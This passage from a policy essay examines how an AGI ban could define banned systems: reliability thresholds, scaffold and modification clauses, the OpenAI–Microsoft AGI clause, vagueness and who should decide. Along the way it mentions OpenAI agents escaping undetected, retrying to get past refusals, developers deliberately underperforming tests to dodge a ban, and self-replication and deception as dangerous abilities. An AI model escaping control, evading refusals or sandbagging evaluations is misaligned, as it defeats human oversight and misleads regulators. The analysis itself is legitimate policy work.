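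S. 2938, the Senate bill on testing, comes closest to explicitly requiring reliability, because its definition of superintelligence requires a system to be able to operate "effectively" as well as autonomously for long stretches. But according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises legislation, the bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes scheming, loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, "or attempts thereof", so a failed attempt still counts as an incident.

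Aguirre's essay is less consistent about reliability. In the main text, he expects AI that competes with human experts to do "technical work you can count on" and to make dumb mistakes only rarely. But the tests of autonomy, generality and intelligence in Appendix D include no such requirement. A developer might still argue that a system can't match human experts if it makes errors no expert would make.

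Appendix C treats reliability almost the opposite way. One of its safe harbors from strict liability is for AI that is "guaranteed to be safe, secure, and controllable", and unpredictable failures would make it harder for a system to qualify. The developer could instead seek the safe harbor for weak AI, but would have to show that the system performs below expert level at the tasks it was built for, which few companies would want to say publicly about their own product.

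### When one success is enough

The lack of a reliability requirement may look like an oversight, but there is a good reason for it. A system too unreliable to employ can still do serious harm if it only has to succeed once. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A 30% chance per try becomes

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

over ten tries. A bank would not hire a clerk who got 30% of transactions right, but a thief would be delighted with a program that broke into 30% of banks.

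Software is easy to run many times. If an agent has one chance in a thousand of breaking into a company, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent agents gets in. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 worked together, so this calculation doesn't describe their attack. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who asks in 300 independent ways has about a 95% chance of getting an answer.

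Repeated tries help less than the formula suggests when they fail for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception with 2,876 questions, gives a clear example. Eight models tried each question three times, and all 24 tries failed on 16% of the questions. On counting questions, that share was 61.8%. Even the weakest model got 4.6% of the counting questions right, so if every try had independently had that small chance of success, all 24 would have failed on only

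(1 − 0.046)^24 ≈ 32%

of them. Some questions are simply beyond these models, however often anyone asks.

METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that retrying would fix only some failures. On only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon did the model succeed on some tries and fail on others. If it had an even chance on each of those tasks, ten tries would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 67%, compared with 99.9% if every try at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

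Attackers can partly get around this by switching to a different model or rewording the request. They can also choose another target, because they don't usually need to solve one particular problem.

Defenders can also interrupt the attempts. Let d be the chance that a failed try alerts someone who then stops the attack. If the attacker keeps going until success or discovery, and every try is otherwise independent, the chance of success is

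q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

With q at 30% and d at 50%, the chance of success is 46%, less than half the 97% that ten undisturbed tries would give. An agent's unreliability can therefore provide real protection, but only if somebody is monitoring it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July escape, which suggests that d can be very low even at a leading AI company.

Harmful plans with many steps seem safer still. At 30% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps in a row is about 3 in 100 billion. But if an attacker can see which step failed and try it again, up to ten times, each step succeeds about 97% of the time and the whole plan about

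(1 − 0.7^10)^20 ≈ 56%

of the time. The attacker is then roughly where Aguirre's 20-step worker was. Hacking often allows this kind of patience, because someone can test an attack on a private copy of the software until it works. Sending a threat or seizing a power station doesn't, because the victim responds to the first attempt. A plan to disempower humanity would probably contain many steps of this second kind.

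### Which purposes make reliability relevant

Whether a ban should cover only reliable systems depends on what it is meant to prevent. The case for this limit is strongest if the main worry is that AI will replace workers, since employers care about dependable results. Under such a limit, most current agents would stay legal.

Even there, an unreliable agent can replace a lot of labor. Say it gets 80% of tasks right, checking each result takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and a person redoes the failures from scratch. The human time per task is

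0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

of what it was, so three people could do the work of ten. The remaining jobs would consist largely of checking, which is why the agent would not count as a full replacement. A legislator worried about unemployment might not care about the distinction.

Reliability matters much less for deliberate misuse, because the criminal checks the output. If an agent writes ten pieces of malicious code and one works, the criminal can use that one. Reliability matters more where mistakes are hard to spot. Someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may lose months to one confident wrong answer, so a model that often guesses would be less useful to them.

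Unreliability is a weak reason to exempt a system from a ban on recursive self-improvement. Most research ideas fail anyway, and a laboratory can run a hundred experiments and build on the best. Without help, OpenAI's agents already complete close to half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They would be much less useful if nobody could tell which tasks had succeeded, but many AI experiments end in a score that a computer can check.

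If legislators mainly fear accidents and loss of control, exempting unreliable systems would be perverse, because the riskiest agents would escape the rules while reliable ones had to comply. An agent that deletes a database does harm because it is both unreliable and free to act. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

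An AI takeover that involved outmanoeuvring governments for months would require a system far more dependable than any present agent, so frequent failure is good evidence that today's agents can't yet carry one out. But that evidence could soon be out of date. An agent that learned to repair nine errors in ten could complete tasks about ten times as long, and some of that improvement might come from a better scaffold instead of a new model. A ban that applied only once systems had been proven reliable could easily come too late.

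A reliability threshold would also be easy to evade. If a law covered only systems that succeed at least 95% of the time, a developer could make a model refuse one request in ten at random. The model would be legal, and users could get around a refusal by asking again. A phrase such as "can easily be modified" might close this loophole if a regulator could show that the failures were removable.

Reliability makes more sense as a condition of a licence than as part of the definition of a banned system. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, with stricter levels for agents that act without human review. Aguirre's top licensing tier similarly requires the developer to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm. Under such rules, the developer has to show that the system is dependable, and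 random failures count against the system instead of making it legal.

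## One model in many products, and who decides its status

Any test of an AI system has to be applied to something specific, such as a model or a product built on it. If a law applied only to the product as sold, a chat window running GPT-6.2 Astra might be legal and an agent running it illegal, even though a programmer can turn the chat window into the agent by adding a scaffold. Several proposals therefore include a modification clause, which extends a definition to cover what a system could do if someone modified it.

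### How far the modification clauses reach

The summary by Sanders and Casar covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match people's. In Appendix D, Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to" carry out tasks with many steps without much oversight. His Appendix C offers a safe harbor for passive AI, but only if the AI can do very little on its own "even under modest modification".

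"Easily" refers to the effort a modification takes, while "modest" refers to its size. A specialist team might take a year to build a scaffold that leaves the model's weights unchanged, which is arguably a modest modification but not an easy one. A hobbyist with public instructions may need only a day to retrain a downloaded model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, even though this changes the weights.

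The verbs differ too. Under the Sanders and Casar wording, Anthropic could argue that a scaffold doesn't modify Claude because the weights stay the same, just as a new trailer doesn't modify a truck. That argument is much weaker under "made to", since a scaffold plainly makes a model act. A court would probably reject it even under the Sanders and Casar wording, because adding software is often the cheapest way to extend what a model can do, and the clause would cover very little if scaffolds didn't count.

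None of these clauses specifies who does the modifying. Someone who uses ChatGPT through a website can't turn it into a different product, but a company that pays for OpenAI's programming interface can, and OpenAI can do it for everyone at once. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify it. Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model, and that closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

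American federal law uses similar wording in defining a machine gun, which includes a weapon that "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically. Judges have interpreted "readily" by looking at the time, cost, skill, equipment and parts the job takes. In 1973 an appeals court applied the term to a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. By that standard, connecting a current chat model to a published scaffold is very easy.

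A plain chat assistant can therefore count as an agent under Appendix D if its model works well in a scaffold. GPT-4 does not count because it worked badly in one. GPT-6.2 Astra works well in one, so on a literal reading its chat assistant moves up to RT-3, although it would belong in RT-2 if judged only as the product being sold.

Aguirre admits that very capable general systems may be hard to keep passive, and suggests two ways to try. Developers could train "myopic" models that are deliberately bad at planning, or build "oracle" systems that tend to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make an assistant worse at ordinary work. For example, someone who asks how to move a customer database needs a plan, which a myopic model would be bad at making, and an oracle would tend to avoid the question.

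The clause gives a company no credit for selling the more restrained product, as with the approval step in Dots. One solution would be to judge the model in a good scaffold when deciding whether anyone may train it, and each product as sold when deciding whether anyone may offer it. Appendix D already has separate requirements for training and deployment, but it assigns each system one tier for both.

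### Claude Opus 5 with and without a scaffold

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Four weeks later, on 21 August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the same model, with its weights unchanged, had scored 100% on the benchmark's 25 public games and completed all 183 levels when run in a scaffold called AVO.

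AVO gives the model each position as a 64 × 64 grid of text, along with the available actions but no rules or goal. The scaffold's two main additions are a persistent memory of earlier attempts and reasoning, which lets the agent continue when its context window fills up, and a supervisor that detects repeated, unproductive moves and redirects the agent to a new strategy. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up low-level code for its chips, in a seven-day run in which AVO explored more than 500 approaches. For the games, the team replaced only the task-specific tools and evaluation.

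François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, objected within hours. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he replied that a perfect score on the public demonstration games is not a perfect score on the benchmark. He compared the claim to saying you have finished a video game after clearing the tutorial. ARC Prize withholds other games for the scores that count, and AVO had no results on those games.

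NVIDIA also warns against treating the rise from 30% to 100% as a measure of AVO's contribution, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and evaluation setups. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still cited the score on an earnings call and said that AGI had already arrived for many tasks, 新智元 reports.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are better evidence, because ARC Prize tested it on the held-back games with two scaffolds. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold (Forlini's figure was 66%) and 98.6% with one suited to OpenAI's models. So Chollet's objection to AVO's score is right, but a scaffold can also raise scores on unfamiliar games.

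The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard one. Astra's best run in the second harness scored 99.9% and cost about $7,000 less than its best run in the standard one.

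These changes are easy to make because, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, both features are settings in its programming interface. Turning them on tripled scores on the public games, and they are already on in ChatGPT and Codex. The version of Astra that scores 62.7% is therefore the unusual one, and a regulator could count the higher score without a modification clause.

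Opus 5 is a harder case because the improvement came from outsiders. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with a scaffold whose code anyone can download. If a law set the limit at 90% on these games, Opus 5 could have been legal on the day Anthropic released it and illegal a few weeks later, without Anthropic doing anything. The Sanders and Casar bill also bans possession of prohibited systems, so a developer could end up breaking the law because a stranger uploaded code. A statute could prevent this with a grace period or a fixed date on which the regulator judges each model.

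A ban would also reverse the incentive to report high scores. OpenAI had good reason to show that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. If a score of 90% were illegal, its lawyers would presumably defend the standard harness as the only fair test, and the regulator would have to look for the settings that raise the score.

### A scaffold that nobody has built

Todd disagrees with people who say that present models are already AGI and only need the right scaffold. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' raw skills. Even if only the scaffold were missing, he argues, getting it right is a big part of the challenge, and "If it's not been built yet, then we don't yet have AGI."

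That is a good answer to whether AGI has arrived, and it gives developers a decent defence under a modification clause. If many skilled programmers have all failed to build a scaffold that lets a model run a company, nobody can "easily" make the model do it.

But Todd was writing in spring 2026, and the defence can quickly become outdated. 新智元 counts three scaffolds with which Opus 5 got a perfect score on the public games. The first, Tycho, did so at the end of July, about a week after ARC Prize published the 30% result. So if a model has no suitable scaffold on the day it is released, that is weak evidence about what it will do a month later.

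Games make this kind of engineering unusually fast because every attempt produces a score. Todd's point probably still holds for work like his bathroom example, where each trial of a scaffold might take two months and produce no score.

A reader who commented on Todd's essay pointed out that people's abilities also depend on their tools. A mathematician with a pencil can do far more than one without, and software helps further. ARC Prize ran into this problem when it tried Astra in a third scaffold that could execute code. Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game, while the human testers had not even had a scratch pad. A definition that refers to human performance therefore also has to specify which tools the people may use.

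### GPT-4 in court and the Microsoft clause

Whether a model counts as AGI has had legal consequences twice, both times because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and received a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded AGI.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, sued it in a California court in February 2024. He alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and he asked the court to declare this. He cited GPT-4's exam results and a paper in which Microsoft researchers had described the model as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

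The court never ruled on the claim, because Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court that August, accusing OpenAI's founders of misleading him about the organization's non-profit mission.

A judge would have had to choose a definition before looking at any evidence. GPT-4 was AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but not by those of Hendrycks and colleagues or OpenAI's charter. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. That threshold is definite, but it measures commercial success rather than what a system can do.

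Another problem with the agreement was that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, even though OpenAI stood to gain from saying it had. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI before then, so the panel's decision mattered much less.

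OpenAI never made a declaration, so the panel had nothing to verify. The companies then revised their agreement again, and Siegler reports that the contractual trigger was gone by the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

Microsoft and OpenAI could have written any definition of AGI and hired any experts, but they eventually chose a calendar date instead. Legislators can't do the same, because a ban on AGI has to apply whenever AGI arrives.

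### Vague terms and prison sentences

Vagueness is a more serious defect in a criminal law than in a contract, where it costs the parties money. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, someone could go to prison for up to 20 years for building something that nobody could have told them was illegal.

American courts can strike down a criminal law if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for certain violent crimes. The clause included any crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, and they kept reaching different answers. The Court did not object in general to terms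 like "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what someone actually did.

By this standard, "exceeds human performance in most tasks" might survive, because a jury could apply it to a real model and real test results. The modification clause is more vulnerable to challenge, since a jury would have to imagine a modified version of the model and estimate how well it would perform, which is close to what the Court rejected. Judges have applied a similar clause in the machine-gun law for decades, but a gunsmith can test a gun by restoring it and firing it. Engineers can test a model in every scaffold they know about and still miss one that would make it meet the definition.

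Vagueness also gives prosecutors too much choice over whom to charge. If the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all arguably meet a ban's definition of AGI, an administration could single out the company it likes least.

It may also weaken the law. A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor. At a trial over GPT-6 Astra, each side could find well-known experts to support its view of whether the model is AGI, and a jury might well acquit. Such a law would lead cautious companies to give up useful products without stopping companies that were willing to risk a trial from building what they liked.

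### Hernandez's case for listing precursors

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI safety, objects to proposals that would ban whatever could lead to human extinction, because a law has to apply before the harm and nobody would be left to enforce it afterward. Hernandez proposes replacing the general definition with a list of specific abilities that make a catastrophe possible.

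Courts use vague terms in other areas too, but Hernandez argues that society can survive the mistakes there. If a jury convicts someone of manslaughter when the crime was murder, the result is tragic, but civilisation continues. The threat of prison also deters most people from coming close to breaking the law. Hernandez expects an AGI ban to look more like the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which rely on fines, apply once a company markets or uses a system, and leave the company free to build the same system internally. Companies would treat those fines as a business cost. They would also treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, following the letter of the rules while escaping perhaps 80% of the intended effect.

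The alternative is to copy arms control, which sets numerical limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Hernandez mentions the ability to replicate without help, to acquire resources at scale and to deceive systematically as possible equivalents for AI. A developer would be liable for crossing a threshold whatever its intentions, as an exporter can be for supplying restricted software without a licence. Hernandez predicts that if nobody defines such thresholds, policymakers will use training compute instead because it is easy to measure, and companies will find ways around it.

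The argument against outcomes goes a little too far. A law can ban the ability to cause a disaster without waiting for the disaster, and the disempowerment clause in the Sanders and Casar bill is an attempt to do so. But nobody can safely test for that ability. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another server is much more practical, so Hernandez's remedy still makes sense.

The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. First, the numbers mostly trigger scrutiny rather than define what is forbidden. International inspectors use the 8- and 25-kilogram figures to decide how closely to watch a country's material, and the missile figure comes from a set of export guidelines. Second, and more importantly, a model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, while plutonium weighs the same in any container. A list of abilities therefore still needs a modification clause.

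Drafters would also have to write each item much more precisely than the Sanders and Casar bill does. For replication, a usable threshold might be that the model copies its weights to a computer outside its developer's control and obtains the money to keep running, in at least one of 20 attempts, using any scaffold public at the time. Two laboratories could run that test and would usually agree on the result. Deception is harder to define, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play.

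A ban based on a precise list can still fail to achieve its purpose. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named particular models and features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling very similar rifles. An AI developer could likewise train a model to fail the replication test while leaving it just as good at hacking.

Writing a precise rule also takes time, because nobody knows exactly which abilities make a system dangerous, and delay makes a ban harder to pass. That is a reason to start with a broad rule and narrow it as the evidence improves. This approach suits licences better than prison terms, because a company can recover from a delayed licence, but an engineer can't get back several years spent in prison.

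### Court, agency, panel or safety case

The choice of who applies a law's definition of a banned system determines who wins a doubtful case, such as one where the evidence makes it 30% or 70% likely that a model meets the definition.

| Who decides | What they have to settle | 30% likely | 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Has the prosecutor proved it beyond reasonable doubt? | Legal | Legal |
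| Agency weighing the evidence | Is it more likely than not? | Legal | Banned |
| Expert panel voting by majority | Do most members think so? | Probably legal | Probably banned |
| Reviewer of a safety case | Has the developer shown that it is very unlikely? | Not approved | Not approved |

Courts are the most independent of the four, and they hear both sides in public. But they act only when somebody brings a case, and that person may have other motives, as Musk did because he owned a rival company. Courts are also slow compared with model releases. Musk's first suit lasted 103 days without a ruling on GPT-4, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days.

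An agency can start earlier and repeat its tests. The one that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of AI experts. Aguirre also wants agencies to do this work, and cites the American regulators of aviation and medicines as imperfect but vital to their industries. However, an agency's decisions are open to political pressure, and American courts may overrule them. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress left the phrase "most domains or tasks" undefined, a judge would eventually decide what it meant, unless Congress expressly gave the agency the power to define it.

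An expert panel would know more than a judge, though it helps less than one might hope. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time:

10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 ≈ 84%

That improvement depends on the experts making independent mistakes about the same question. Chen and Marcus disagree about AGI largely because they have different ideas of what intelligence is, and adding three more philosophers would not resolve that difference. A panel works better if the statute gives it a fixed definition, as a judge gives a jury instructions. It would also need the power to open a case itself. The Microsoft panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and no company would make that declaration under a ban.

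A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best. That burden is heavy, because the developer would have to test a great many scaffolds to show that the model is passive even under modest modification, and the case could still fail if someone later published a better scaffold.

Aguirre proposes that groups of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, write the standards that define terms such as "passive" and "narrow". These groups would also advise on how courts should interpret liability when a developer hasn't claimed a safe harbor. Companies understand the technology, but they would be helping to define the terms that determine their own liability.

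These methods can be combined. Congress could make it a crime to train or release a large model without the agency's approval, instead of making it a crime to build AGI. The developer would submit a safety case, the agency would decide with advice from a panel, and the company could appeal to a court. A jury would then only have to decide whether the company had approval, and executives would know before training began whether they were breaking the law. The agency might still misjudge what counts as AGI, but if it was too strict, the company would lose a product, and nobody would go to prison for misjudging whether a model was AGI.
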